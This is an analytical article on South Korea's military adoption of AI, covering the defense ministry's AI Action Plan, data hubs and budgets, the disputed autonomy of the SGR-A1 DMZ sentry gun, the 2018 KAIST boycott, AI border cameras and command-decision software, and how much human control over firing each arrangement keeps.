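# South Korean military AI: defense ministry plans and autonomous systems

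## Why and how the defense ministry is adopting AI

South Korea's armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for border surveillance, command systems, drones and guided weapons. They face North Korea across the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about four kilometers wide that has separated the two countries since the 1953 armistice. No peace treaty followed, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. The line down the middle of the strip is about 248 kilometers long, and soldiers still search the ground beside it on foot. 김 (2026), in *[K-국방 AX] MDL 남쪽 10m의 경고…줄어드는 병력, 다가온 위협*, reports that two mines exploded on September 21, 2026, while a party was opening a patrol path. The explosions injured three soldiers, and the battalion commander reportedly lost a foot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that North Korea had laid the mines about ten meters south of the line.

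South Korea relies on conscription, and it is running short of young men. By 김's figures, the armed forces shrank from about 620,000 members in 2017 to about 450,000 in July 2025. The country had about 230,000 men aged 20 in 2025 and will have about 140,000 in 2040.

The other pressure is the planned transfer of wartime command to South Korea. If war came now, an American general would lead the combined South Korean and US forces. President Lee Jae Myung's government wants to take over wartime operational control by 2030 at the latest, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026). *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) gives 2028 as the target. Either way, Seoul first has to acquire surveillance and command systems that it now partly relies on the US to provide.

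AI's effect on the use of force depends on what role people keep in the decision to fire. For example, a gun on the border fence might have a camera and software that recognizes human figures, and detect someone approaching. If the gun cannot fire until a soldier approves that shot, the soldier is "in the loop". If it will fire after ten seconds unless the soldier presses a stop button, the soldier is "on the loop". If it fires with nobody watching or able to step in, people are "out of the loop". In the last two cases the gun is an autonomous weapon, because once switched on it can select and attack targets without further human action. The hardware may be identical in all three cases, which mattered in the dispute over the SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot for the DMZ.

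### The manpower argument

In November 2025, Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back told a review meeting that with troop numbers falling, AI was "no longer optional but an essential element of military strength" (Ministry of National Defense, *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation*, 2025). The government made the same case in February 2026 in the Republic of Korea AI Action Plan (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026), which projects a standing force of 350,000 in 2040. 김 mentions a recent projection in the high 200,000s if the conscription system does not change.

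The forecasts differ, but the decline in conscripts is hard to dispute, because the men who will turn 20 in 2040 are already born. The border will be as long as it is now. This is a reason to use machines to watch, carry loads and clear mines, but not to let weapons fire without human approval. 김, a former soldier who heads a defense research center at Sungkyunkwan University, recommends roughly this approach, with machines entering dangerous places first while people judge and decide from a step behind.

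They do create pressure in that direction, though. Assigning one soldier to watch each gun frees no soldiers, but having one soldier approve shots for ten guns frees nine, provided the guns seldom need approval at the same time. When several do, the soldier must either let some targets wait or let the guns fire unless stopped. The second choice moves the soldier from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and the choice will come up more often as the number of soldiers per machine falls.

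### Who plans, buys and builds

The Ministry of National Defense sets policy, draws up the budget and answers to the National Assembly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff command operations and specify the capabilities the forces need. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys the weapons, and the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), the state laboratory for military research, develops many of them. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps then use these weapons.

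The presidential National AI Strategy Committee, which began work in September 2025, ranks above the defense ministry on AI matters but not on military ones. It has no purchasing or command role, but it gives ministries recommendations with deadlines. The Action Plan contains 326 of these recommendations, and the defense ministry leads on 23.

This division of labor affects human control because a requirement that a person approve each attack would have to remain in place at every stage: the Joint Chiefs' statement of need, DAPA's contract, the developer's design, and the settings a unit chooses in the field.

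### From Defense Innovation 4.0 to the AI Action Plan

The government of President Yoon Suk Yeol, Lee's predecessor, published the first of the current plans, Defense Innovation 4.0, in 2023. The "4.0" refers to the fourth overhaul of the armed forces since 1988, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Innovation 4.0*. The plan covered five areas: countering North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, military strategy, high-technology forces, the structure and training of the military, and the system for research and procurement. The ministry planned for uncrewed systems to progress from remote control to semi-autonomous and then fully autonomous operation. These stages do not determine who decides to fire, because a vehicle that drives itself can still require a person's approval to shoot.

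The same program called for a Defense AI Center, which opened at ADD in 2024. By July 2026 ADD had a body called 국방인공지능기술연구원, roughly the Defense AI Technology Research Institute. 정 (2026) identifies its head as Kwak Ki-ho (곽기호) in *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*. The institute is probably the 2024 center renamed or enlarged, but that is an inference.

Under Lee, who took office in 2025, the ministry began to talk less about studying AI and more about adopting it. Citing a ministry official, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea to move decisively in adopting AI in defense operations* that administration, manpower management and surveillance would come first, and that large-scale combat uses would take longer because the technology was not ready. The November 2025 meeting under Ahn kept to that order. The ministry would improve administration and infrastructure in the short term, and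 later add "AI policy staff" to support the minister and "AI combat staff" to assist commanders. These seem to be software, since Choi lists an "AI Staff Officer" model targeted for 2028.

The committee released a draft of the Action Plan on December 15, 2025 and the final text in February 2026. Its defense chapter contains seven tasks, numbered 74 to 80, and 21 recommendations. The government calls the whole effort "defense AX", where AX stands for AI transformation.

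| Task | Main things the ministry has to deliver | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 74. Governance | A chief AI officer for defense, a defense AI committee and an advisory committee | Mid-2026 |
| 75. Acquisition | A procurement system suited to AI; updates to AI functions at least every six months | Mid-2026; 2030 |
| 76. Data | Rules for sorting data by security grade; a data catalog; a military-only AI data center | Mid-2026; mid-2027; end of 2030 |
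| 77. Training | AI master's degrees for serving officers and noncommissioned officers | Start in spring 2027 |
| 78. Security | Regular mock attacks on AI systems; AI security technology in all defense systems | From late 2026; end of 2030 |
| 79. AX in the forces | A defense foundation model; AI systems for non-combat use, then for combat | End of 2027; end of 2029; end of 2030 |
| 80. Arms industry | New contract and procurement rules; a place among the top four arms exporters | End of 2026; 2030 |

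The most radical proposal, Task 75, is to overhaul military procurement. South Korea takes 10 to 20 years to acquire a weapon by the traditional route, while AI technology is replaced every 6 to 12 months. The committee says no procurement system for software exists and wants the ministry to create one. It also wants the ministry to replace the fixed sequence of requirement, development and testing with short repeated cycles, and to merge the separate systems for weapons and support equipment. The chapter does not discuss a drawback of faster updates. If a weapon's software changes every six months, a test showing that the weapon waits for human approval is valid for only six months.

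The foundation model in task 79 is a large general-purpose AI model that the military can adapt to many jobs. The defense ministry and the science ministry are to build it on top of a Korean civilian model, in keeping with the "sovereign AI" aim described in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026). Under the recommendation, the model is to have a testing and certification process and a rollback system that can restore an earlier version when it makes errors. By the end of 2027, the defense ministry must also have a way to evaluate the security and reliability of all defense AI systems.

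These safeguards are real, but they concern whether the software works. None of the 21 recommendations specifies the step at which a person must approve an attack. In explaining why officers need AI degrees, 국가인공지능전략위원회 even says that combat systems that mix crewed and uncrewed vehicles and minimize human intervention are already becoming a reality. A binding rule would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the National Defense AI bill, which the ministry hopes will be enacted by the end of 2026.

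### The January 2026 reorganization

Choi attributes the slow progress of defense AI before 2026 to a shortage of staff and, above all, to the lack of anyone in charge. The ministry, DAPA, the services and the research institutes were each partly responsible for planning, coordinating and running AI projects. Nobody could move money or data across all of them, and nobody was clearly accountable when a project stalled. The committee gives a similar diagnosis and adds that, without a single authority, different bodies could pay for overlapping work.

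A reorganization of the ministry, still under Ahn, took effect on January 2, 2026. It created a deputy minister's post with authority over combat power, logistics and information systems, the fields where the ministry most wants AI. It also set up a Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau to run AI policy and data strategy, which several offices had previously shared.

It is less certain how well this fixes the problem. The Action Plan, published a month later, still called for a chief AI officer and a defense AI committee with the power to review and decide on projects. The new deputy minister seems the natural choice for chief AI officer, but DAPA remains a separate agency, and the services have their own headquarters and AI plans. In October 2026 the ministry, by then under Kang Shin-chul, told parliament that the post and the bureau were in place and could coordinate everything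 from acquisition to operation. *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* (이, 2026) summarizes the ministry's report, which describes the structure but not yet its results.

### How a company gets military data

Software that recognizes tanks has to be trained on pictures of tanks, but the South Korean military classifies most of its data as secret. Even established arms makers have limited access. The ministry's five "Defense AX hubs" are meant to address this problem.

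Adoption begins with a problem that a military service wants solved. 이데일리's *서울시·공군, AI 국방 협력 거점 가동…2030년까지 AX 과제 연 5개 발굴* (2026) reported that the Air Force hub at Yangjae plans to pick five such problems a year until 2030. 서울Pn's *서울시가 판 펼친 ‘공군AX거점’서 K방산 경쟁력 높인다* (2026) mentions drafting combat plans and identifying targets as tasks for joint research with startups.

The military then has to find the relevant data and check its security grade. The catalog in the Action Plan should make this easier, but the ministry has until mid-2027 to finish it. The data is then de-identified, which means removing details that could reveal people's identities or other sensitive facts. The company's engineers can then work with the data in a "Defense Data Safe Zone" at the hub, which Choi describes as a closed research environment. The zone is closed so that a company can build something from the data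 without the data leaking out. If the result looks useful, the ministry can turn it into a product through its fast-track program, AX Sprint. The Action Plan would open military data to domestic organizations only.

All five sites need computers as well as security. Hannam University will build and run the shared AI infrastructure with 26.8 billion won (about $20 million) through 2030, according to *한남대, 268억 규모 '국방 AI 인재양성사업' 주관기관 선정* (양, 2026).

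| Hub | Military user | Focus | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangyo, south of Seoul | Army | Robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and chemical reconnaissance | Open since October 12 |
| Yangjae, southern Seoul | Air Force | Automated target recognition | Open since October 28 |
| Busan | Navy and Marine Corps | Maritime logistics | Open by November 9 |
| Daejeon | Army | Agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself | No known opening |
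| Yongsan, central Seoul | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Command and control, using classified data | No known opening |

Kang opened the Pangyo hub himself. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) describes the division of subjects, and *부산에 해군-해병대 국방 AX 거점 들어서* (조, 2026) reports on the Busan hub. Daejeon and the Army signed a cooperation agreement on September 28 (박, 2026, *대전시-육군, 방산 인공지능 전환 협력체계 구축*), but this does not show that a hub has opened there. The program is running late. The Action Plan called for the hubs by the middle of 2026, and on October 7 the ministry told parliament that it would have all five in place that month. It also promised to finish widening private access to the data by December.

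The defense ministry has had an AI development platform since 2023, but it offers only ordinary-grade data from fields such as logistics, personnel and finance. Much of the data from command systems and weapons is classified, so developers could not use it there. 강 (2026), in *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수*, described a 21.4-billion-won upgrade that would let AI models train on classified material. The ministry plans to require multi-factor authentication, encrypt the data in storage and in transit, and keep a history of each dataset. The work should take about 15 months from the signing of the contract, so it would finish in late 2027 at the earliest.

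The Yangjae tasks show why this matters for human control, even though no hub fires weapons. A pilot who approves every attack is in the loop, but software has already labeled the target and may have helped draft the plan. The label's accuracy depends on the data behind it. If the label is wrong and the pilot has no other way to check it, requiring the pilot's approval does little to prevent a mistaken attack.

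### What the ministry spends

In September 2026 the ministry proposed spending 772.7 billion won ($568 million) in 2027 on AI-based systems and manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed vehicles or aircraft operate together with drones or robots. MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026) gives the increase as 55.5 percent, which implies a 2026 figure of about 497 billion won. AI and teaming would take about 1 percent of the proposed 2027 defense budget of 73.3 trillion won. The National Assembly decides the final amounts.

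One percent is a small share for something the ministry calls essential, though the growth is fast. The Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years* puts personnel costs at 23.7 trillion won in 2026, or 36 percent of the budget. That is nearly 48 times the implied AI figure for the same year. The 1 percent figure somewhat understates the role of AI, because a fighter or missile that uses AI may be budgeted under another heading.

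Other published totals for "AI" count different things, so they can't be meaningfully added or compared. Choi reports 142.7 billion won in 2026 for a group of projects that includes AI-based command, intelligence analysis and target identification, four times the previous year's amount. The same paper lists 349.5 billion won for a future defense technology project and more than 3 trillion won by 2027 for ten strategic technologies, one of which is AI.

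The ministry's 8.2 percent increase in the total budget for 2027 is measured from 67.7 trillion won in 2026, but its five-year table shows 65.9 trillion for that year. Measured from the lower figure, the increase is about 11 percent. Money added during 2026 might explain the gap. Reported figures for spending on the transfer of wartime command differ more widely. The Korea Times gives 21.3 trillion won for 2027, while Nishanth P and Sankar give 12.17 trillion in *South Korea's defence budget to exceed USD50 billion for first time*. The two totals evidently cover different lists of equipment.

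## The DMZ sentry robots and the KAIST boycott

South Korea tried to replace border guards with machines long before the current plans. Its best-known attempt is the SGR-A1, a fixed gun with cameras and software that detects people. The government first funded the project in 2003. Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, led the work with Korea University and had prototypes by 2006. When the commerce ministry presented the robot that September, an official argued that it could help the military cope with a shrinking supply of soldiers. The defense ministry makes a similar argument now. UPI (2006) reported that the government had approved a $32.4 million project, and that the military would test several robots before deploying hundreds from late 2007. Defense officials expected them to relieve tens of thousands of soldiers by 2011. There is no sign of a deployment on that scale.

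### How the gun worked

The machine stood 1.2 meters high and weighed 117 kilograms. Samsung Techwin's *SGR series*, a sales brochure, describes two camera units. One searches, using a low-light camera and a thermal camera. The other follows a target, using a second low-light camera, an illuminator and a laser rangefinder. Because the units work independently, the machine can track one person while it looks for others. The brochure offers the weapon mount as an option. On the border it held a K3, a 5.56-millimeter light machine gun from Daewoo, and some accounts add a 40-millimeter grenade launcher. (The brochure calls the product the SGR-1. The press used both names for the border gun, so some details may belong to a later model.)

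No single account describes a whole encounter, but several together give this sequence:

1. The search cameras pick up something warm or moving. Software then tries to tell whether it is a person, an animal or an object, as Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, explained.
2. The tracking unit locks on, either by itself or because an operator has chosen the target, and the rangefinder measures the distance.
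3. A command center receives a warning and video.
4. The operator speaks to the person through a loudspeaker, or the machine asks for a password. DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots* reproduces a description in which the person must give the code at a distance of ten meters.
5. If the answer is wrong or doesn't come, the response can be an alarm, rubber bullets or machine-gun fire. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, adds that the software could recognize surrender, for example when someone drops a weapon and raises both hands.

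Ten meters is very close for a machine gun, so the password probably mattered more for returning South Korean patrols than for attackers. OC Weekly, relaying a report by the technology site vnunet, likewise said the microphone and speakers were for exchanging passwords with troops. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* reported no sign of speakers or of any warning before firing, but most other accounts contradict it.

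Published camera ranges roughly agree. UPI gave 2.4 miles (about four kilometers) by day and half that at night, while Velez-Green gives two miles by day and one at night. These are distances for detecting a target, and neither account gives a separate distance for telling a person from a deer, which is harder. OC Weekly writes of identifying targets at 2.5 miles, but seems to mean the same camera range. The gun's range is much shorter, about 800 meters according to Velez-Green. Human Rights Watch (2012) gave the weapons' range as two miles, which is implausible for a light machine gun and may be the camera range repeated by mistake.

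### What is known about deployment

StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), an unsourced commentary, describes a year-long trial that ended in the autumn of 2007. By its account, the sensors were unreliable and missed people trying to cross, so the military halted its plans. This would explain why the guns promised for late 2007 did not appear, but no other source confirms this account.

The evidence for the 2010 trial is stronger, because the defense ministry acknowledged it. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) quoted a ministry spokesman as saying that the military had been testing such robots, and that two of them formed a single unit. The unit cost 400 million won (about $330,000). The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that soldiers had installed it in June at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. The price is consistent with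 two guns, since earlier reports gave about $200,000 for one.

Officials would not tell the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes how many guns there were or where they stood. *Machine-gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ*, an online forum post by Summer Wine (2010), reproduces a passage saying that people operated the guns from a command center just south of the zone and that the experiment was to last until the end of the year. Army Technology reported a military official as saying that the robots would go to guard posts along the whole border if the tests succeeded.

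The public evidence establishes only one trial, with one two-gun unit. It is unknown whether the army kept those guns or bought more. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that multiple units were reportedly operational, but gave no number or location. SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* says the number is classified and that it is unclear whether any guns remain on the border. DMZ War asks its readers for news of them.

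### Could it fire without a person's approval?

Many publications describe the SGR-A1 as a gun that can decide to fire. Most of them seem to depend on a few early reports.

The earliest report appears to be vnunet's, from November 2006, which described robots that could identify and shoot a target automatically. It was about a product Samsung hoped to sell, and "automatically" may have meant only that the gun aimed itself. Kumagai's March 2007 article in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an engineers' institute, was much more specific. Human Rights Watch quotes it as saying that the robot had "an automatic mode, in which it can make the decision". That year Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's development team, also told the institute that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green reads this as an admission that the robot could decide. That is possible, but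 Yoo may simply have been describing how Samsung had designed it, so Kumagai's direct statement is better evidence.

Later sources add little evidence that the robot can fire by itself. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a 2008 report for the US Navy, Lin, Abney and Bekey wrote, without citing a source, that a soldier could fire the gun or the robot could do so in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". A 2014 slide by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, published by NDIA, a US defense industry association, closely follows the magazine's wording. Korea Peace Now's *Killer Robots and South Korea* states that "various sources confirmed" the ability. Its linked sources include Kumagai, Lin and colleagues, and several press articles. None of these writers reports having seen the gun fire by itself.

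Samsung denied at least twice that the robots could fire without a person. In 2007 the company told Popular Science that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green quotes both statements. The brochure is consistent with them. It describes an operator firing from a distance while a response team is on its way, and it places "firing control" in the control center. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* quotes sales literature that calls the product a "remote controlled system". The defense ministry's position is less clear. Its spokesman confirmed the 2010 trial to Agence France-Presse but declined to give details.

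Velez-Green objects that neither Samsung nor Seoul could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad publicity. This is a fair reason to discount their denials somewhat, but it applies less to Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban and had no reason to play down the danger. Human Rights Watch quoted Kumagai's report but still wrote that the gun could not fire without a human command.

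The two sides may also be describing different versions or settings of the gun. The 2007 prototype probably had an automatic mode, and soldiers probably had to approve any shot during the 2010 trial. The 2010 guns could have lacked the automatic mode, or soldiers could have kept it switched off, since the same hardware can work either way. A key that physically breaks the firing circuit would be a much better safeguard against unapproved shots than a software setting, but no known manual, contract or test report shows which one the army had.

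The Super aEgis II, a gun turret made by the South Korean firm DoDAAM, raises the same problem. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses it as an example of a robotic sentry weapon. DoDAAM reportedly built the turret to fire by itself and added a human approval step when customers asked for one, though this is unconfirmed. If so, another buyer could choose to do without that step. According to DMZ War, DoDAAM vice-president Park Sung-ho told Reuters that the turret could be used along the DMZ, but this was a sales hope and does not show that the army installed it there.

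### Would such a gun make war less likely?

Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that a sentry gun with its operator on the loop would make war on this border less likely. Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that they make war more likely, because they make it easier to wage for the side that has them.

He assumes that leaders attack when they expect to gain by it and to win, so a stronger defense makes an attack less attractive. This is plausible in general, but it is doubtful that a light machine gun adds much. The Register pointed out that ordinary infantry weapons, let alone tanks or artillery, could easily destroy a fixed gun post, and called the SGR-A1 a "sacrificial tripwire". The gun is unlikely to deter North Korean generals planning an invasion, though it might discourage a small raid.

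Velez-Green next argues that machines make better guards than people because they do not get tired, bored or frightened. This is a good argument for the cameras but not for automatic fire, since a gun that waits for approval has the same cameras. He says himself that such a gun would greatly improve monitoring and reaction.

His argument depends on speed. A soldier who has to approve every shot can lose track when attackers come in waves or at several places at once, and a sniper may escape during the delay. The DMZ is long and Seoul is only 35 miles away, so he thinks the delay could be dangerous. His best point is about many attackers at once, which is the same problem that arises when one soldier approves shots for ten guns. But that is a problem of large attacks, and with a lone intruder the camera's range gives the soldier more time to decide. Someone walking at five kilometers an hour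 across open ground would need nearly 40 minutes to get from four kilometers away to within 800 meters of the gun. Darkness, hills and trees would shorten that a lot, though often not to a few seconds.

This argument is also in tension with his view of the denials. An automatic mode can deter North Korea only if North Korea believes it exists, so Seoul loses part of the benefit if it has to deny the mode. Rumors might deter a little, but they would do so whether or not the gun could fire by itself.

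Velez-Green's last premise is that few innocent people would be at risk. He concedes that the sensors cannot tell combatants from others, but argues that the gun can treat anyone in the DMZ as an enemy because no civilians live there and most North Korean refugees leave through China. If the gun makes a mistake, the operator can shut it down with a signal or by hand.

*False alarms.* South Korean soldiers also patrol the zone, which is why the gun needed a password. Even a low error rate adds up over many guns. Suppose, as an illustration, that 300 guns each made ten detections a night and that one detection in 100,000 led to a wrongful shooting. That would be about 11 wrongful shootings a year. An operator who approves each shot could prevent some of them. A shutdown signal would usually come too late, and Velez-Green accepts that it might not save the first victims.

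Most North Korean refugees go through China, but some may cross the DMZ. StrategyPage (2010) also mentions a South Korean fugitive who crossed it northward in 2009 to escape arrest. A North Korean soldier who came south to defect could well be in uniform and carrying a rifle, which would make him hard for the software to distinguish from an infiltrator.

A gun that recognizes raised hands as surrender is better than one that does not, but it would have to do so at night, through undergrowth, and when people are wounded or do not know which gesture to make. Human Rights Watch argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires an understanding of intentions, which a robot lacks. The human operators in the 2010 trial could at least talk to the person before deciding whether to fire.

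An automatic sentry gun could escalate a border incident by accident. A soldier can hold fire when a patrol seems lost, or when tension is high and a death would be dangerous, but an automatic gun applies the same rule every time. A frightened soldier, though, can also shoot too early. Shooting at intruders does not always lead to a larger conflict. In 2006, for example, StrategyPage reports that South Korean troops twice fired on North Korean soldiers who had crossed the border, and both times the North Koreans withdrew.

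The argument supports automatic fire during a large attack, when hesitation is most dangerous and the people coming south are very likely to be soldiers. It gives little reason to leave automatic fire on in peacetime. An army that accepted this would need a rule about who may turn it on, because that person would in effect decide on every shot that followed.

### The boycott of KAIST

The next big dispute was over the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence, which the state-run university KAIST and the arms maker Hanwha Systems opened on February 20, 2018. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) lists the center's four projects: an AI-based command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system, and object tracking. The opening announcement mentioned joining a global competition to develop autonomous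 arms. Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, said the company would combine AI with existing weapons systems.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister on March 5 to ask whether the center's systems would become weapons. It also asked the government to explain, at the UN talks that April, how people would keep control over selecting and attacking targets, and urged it to pass a national law against fully autonomous weapons. The coalition reminded the minister that South Korea had said at the same forum in 2015 that it was "wary" of weapons without meaningful human control.

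Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST about the center since early March but was not satisfied with the answers, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018). On April 4 he and more than 50 other researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, publicly announced a boycott in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018). They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until Shin gave an assurance that the center would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

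Shin replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on the weapons the letter described. The researchers ended the boycott on April 9, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018). The roboticist Arkin had thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018).

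Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, reproduces the press release that ended the boycott. The release says that Hanwha Systems builds the SGR-A1 sentry gun and that the gun is fully autonomous. Naming Hanwha Systems as the builder was at best imprecise, because the Hanwha group had acquired the gun by buying Samsung Techwin, in 2014 according to SlashGear, and turned that company into Hanwha Techwin. Calling the gun fully autonomous repeats the disputed reports. The researchers also objected that Hanwha made cluster munitions, which are banned by an international convention that South Korea has not joined. Hanwha Systems replied that its parent, Hanwha Corporation, made them.

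The researchers got the assurance they had asked for, but it was only a statement by the university's president. It did not define meaningful human control or provide for outside verification. KAIST removed the announcement of the center's opening from its website and said it would keep working with Hanwha. Shin described the center's aims to Times Higher Education as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He left out the command system and object tracking, the two announced projects closest to a decision to fire. Object tracking can be used with an unarmed camera or a gun, and the promise let KAIST judge which uses were acceptable.

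## Surveillance, command systems and weapons now in use or development

South Korea now uses AI on its border to analyze video and alert a soldier. The software is meant to distinguish people from animals, and it does roughly what the SGR-A1's cameras did, but without a gun. The army has also tested software that recommends weapons to a commander, and firms are developing drones, boats and aircraft that can find targets by themselves. Little beyond the cameras is known to be in regular service.

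### Cameras on the border and the coast

In February 2021 a North Korean man got past the east coast fence through a drainage pipe in the 22nd Infantry Division's sector. He appeared on military cameras ten times, and soldiers missed him eight times even though alarms went off, according to DefenseMirror's *S Korea to Install AI Based Security Systems to Curb Border Defection*. They caught him after hours of searching. The division's commander lost his post over the breach, NK News reported in *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment*.

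The equipment had detected the man, but the guards had not reacted. The same thing may have happened on January 1, 2022, when a civilian crossed the border unnoticed. Aju Daily reported a soldier's claim on Facebook that his unit missed the crossing despite a 40-second sensor alarm.

Fewer false alarms might therefore help more than sharper cameras. If a division's sensors raised 200 alarms a day and only one real intruder came each year, guards would have to check 73,000 alarms to find that person. Software that removed 99 percent of the false alarms would leave about two a day, few enough to check properly. But the software might also remove the real alarm, and the guards wouldn't know they had missed it.

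The military's first attempt was a 2021 trial of software from the company IVS. According to *Border to get robot cameras, AI monitoring*, the software analyzed sounds and movements in camera footage and alerted a control room when it recognized an intruder rather than an animal. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* quotes a military official who complained in 2021 that no local officer in the 22nd Division understood what the promised AI equipment was or how it worked. Officers who don't understand the equipment can hardly judge whether an alarm, or the absence of one, is reliable.

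The system now in service came from a separate DAPA project that began in 2022. The firm S-1 supplied thermal cameras with AI image analysis and finished the work in the 22nd Division's border and coastal units in December 2024, according to DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025). The software is supposed to distinguish people from wildlife. Soldiers presumably still check each alarm, and the published descriptions mention no weapon connected to the cameras. The project was partly a response to false alarms from the old equipment. The claim that the new system is more accurate is plausible but unproven, because no public figures are known for false alarms or missed intrusions before or after the upgrade.

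DAPA plans to use the same technology in a wider border upgrade, according to Janes' *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems*. The 35th Infantry Division also has an AI-based coastal system, which the defense minister inspected in May 2026. In October DAPA gave IntelliVix a 6.2-billion-won order to develop an "AI sentry" that can find people or vehicles 500 meters away in fog, rain or snow. 이데일리's *“500m 밖도 잡는다”…인텔리빅스, 방사청 62억원 수주 ‘AI 경계병’ 개발* (2026) describes it as an aid to guards' judgment.

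The same month, the army told parliament that it would switch from guarding the border and coast mainly with troops to using mainly AI. It will first form border guard groups in each division and then a guard brigade in each corps, according to 박 (2026), in *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화*. If fewer soldiers watch more fence, they will rely more on software to decide where to look.

### Command systems

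A command system collects reports from many units, shows commanders where forces are, and relays their orders. South Korea runs several, and their similar abbreviations make it easy to mistake planned systems for working ones.

| System | Purpose | AI functions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATCIS | Army tactical command | Upgrade prepares for AI-based manned-unmanned teaming | In service; upgrade complete |
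| AKJCCS | Combined South Korean and US operations | Situation analysis and automated decision support | In service since 2015; AI version due in 2029 |
| KJCCS | Links the services' systems under the Joint Chiefs | None in the current hardware replacement | In service; new hardware on the way |
| KCCS | Gradually links and merges the existing systems | Situation analysis and decision support | Planned; contest for the work in 2027 |

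Choi lists ATCIS among the systems that already use AI, but describes its recent upgrade as groundwork for AI. The more ambitious project is the AI version of AKJCCS, for which Hanwha Systems won a 93.7-billion-won contract (about $69 million) in December 2025. It should process large amounts of battlefield data and help commanders judge situations accurately. The new system would be ready in 2029, a year after wartime command would change hands if the transfer took place in 2028. A transfer in 2030 would leave some time to test it.

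The defense ministry also wants a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, for use in KCCS. Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud became the preferred bidder for the 24.2-billion-won project, which means that the ministry negotiates with them first. They beat one other group, made up of LIG Defense & Aerospace (LIG D&A, apparently the new name of LIG Nex1), Samsung SDS, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. *242억원 국방 초거대 AI 사업, 한화시스템 컨소시엄 우선협상대상자 선정* (이, 2026) reports that Hanwha Systems confirmed the result. The project is scheduled to run from September 2026 to February 2030, so the model is in development at most.

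The project has two parts. In the first, the companies are to build a general defense model and a model for joint operations. According to 강 (2026), in *'국방 특화 LLM' 사업 승자는…LIG·삼성SDS 컨소 vs 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소 격돌*, these should track and predict the battlefield situation, assess threats, propose courses of action, and recommend and allocate weapons. The second part is a store of cleaned and standardized data, much of it from the Joint Chiefs, that the models can use in training and when answering. Language models sometimes make up plausible answers, and being able to look things up in this store should make that less frequent.

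A commander who picks one of three plans from such a system still makes the decision, but only among options the software selected. The software may also have written the threat assessment that makes one of them look best. The commander needs an independent way to check its output, as does a pilot shown a target that software has labeled.

LIG D&A lost the contract, but 서울신문's *국방 AI·자율형 방어체계 고도화 박차… LIG D＆A, ‘방산 AX’ 미래 연다* (2026) reports that the firm is still working on decision-support software in a government research project. The project aims to automate operational planning and speed up command decisions.

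### The October 2026 exercise

*Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes an army exercise that covered the whole process from reconnaissance to attack. The exercise, called Army TIGER+, took place on October 14, 2026, at Yangpyeong, near Seoul. Nineteen reconnaissance drones of nine types sent live video to a command post. After a drone identified an enemy position, an AI system recommended weapons for attacking it. Officers reviewed the recommendation, the battalion commander made the final decision, and a 120-millimeter mortar fired. Three suicide drones carrying grenades then attacked a simulated group of enemy troops.

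For the mortar, the commander was in the loop, deciding after the software made its recommendation and before anything fired. The video let him check that something was at the location and looked like an enemy position, and his officers could compare the recommended weapon with the others they had. Bahk does not report whether the system gave reasons or showed how confident it was, or how long the commander took to decide. It is also unclear whether software or a soldier first labeled the position hostile.

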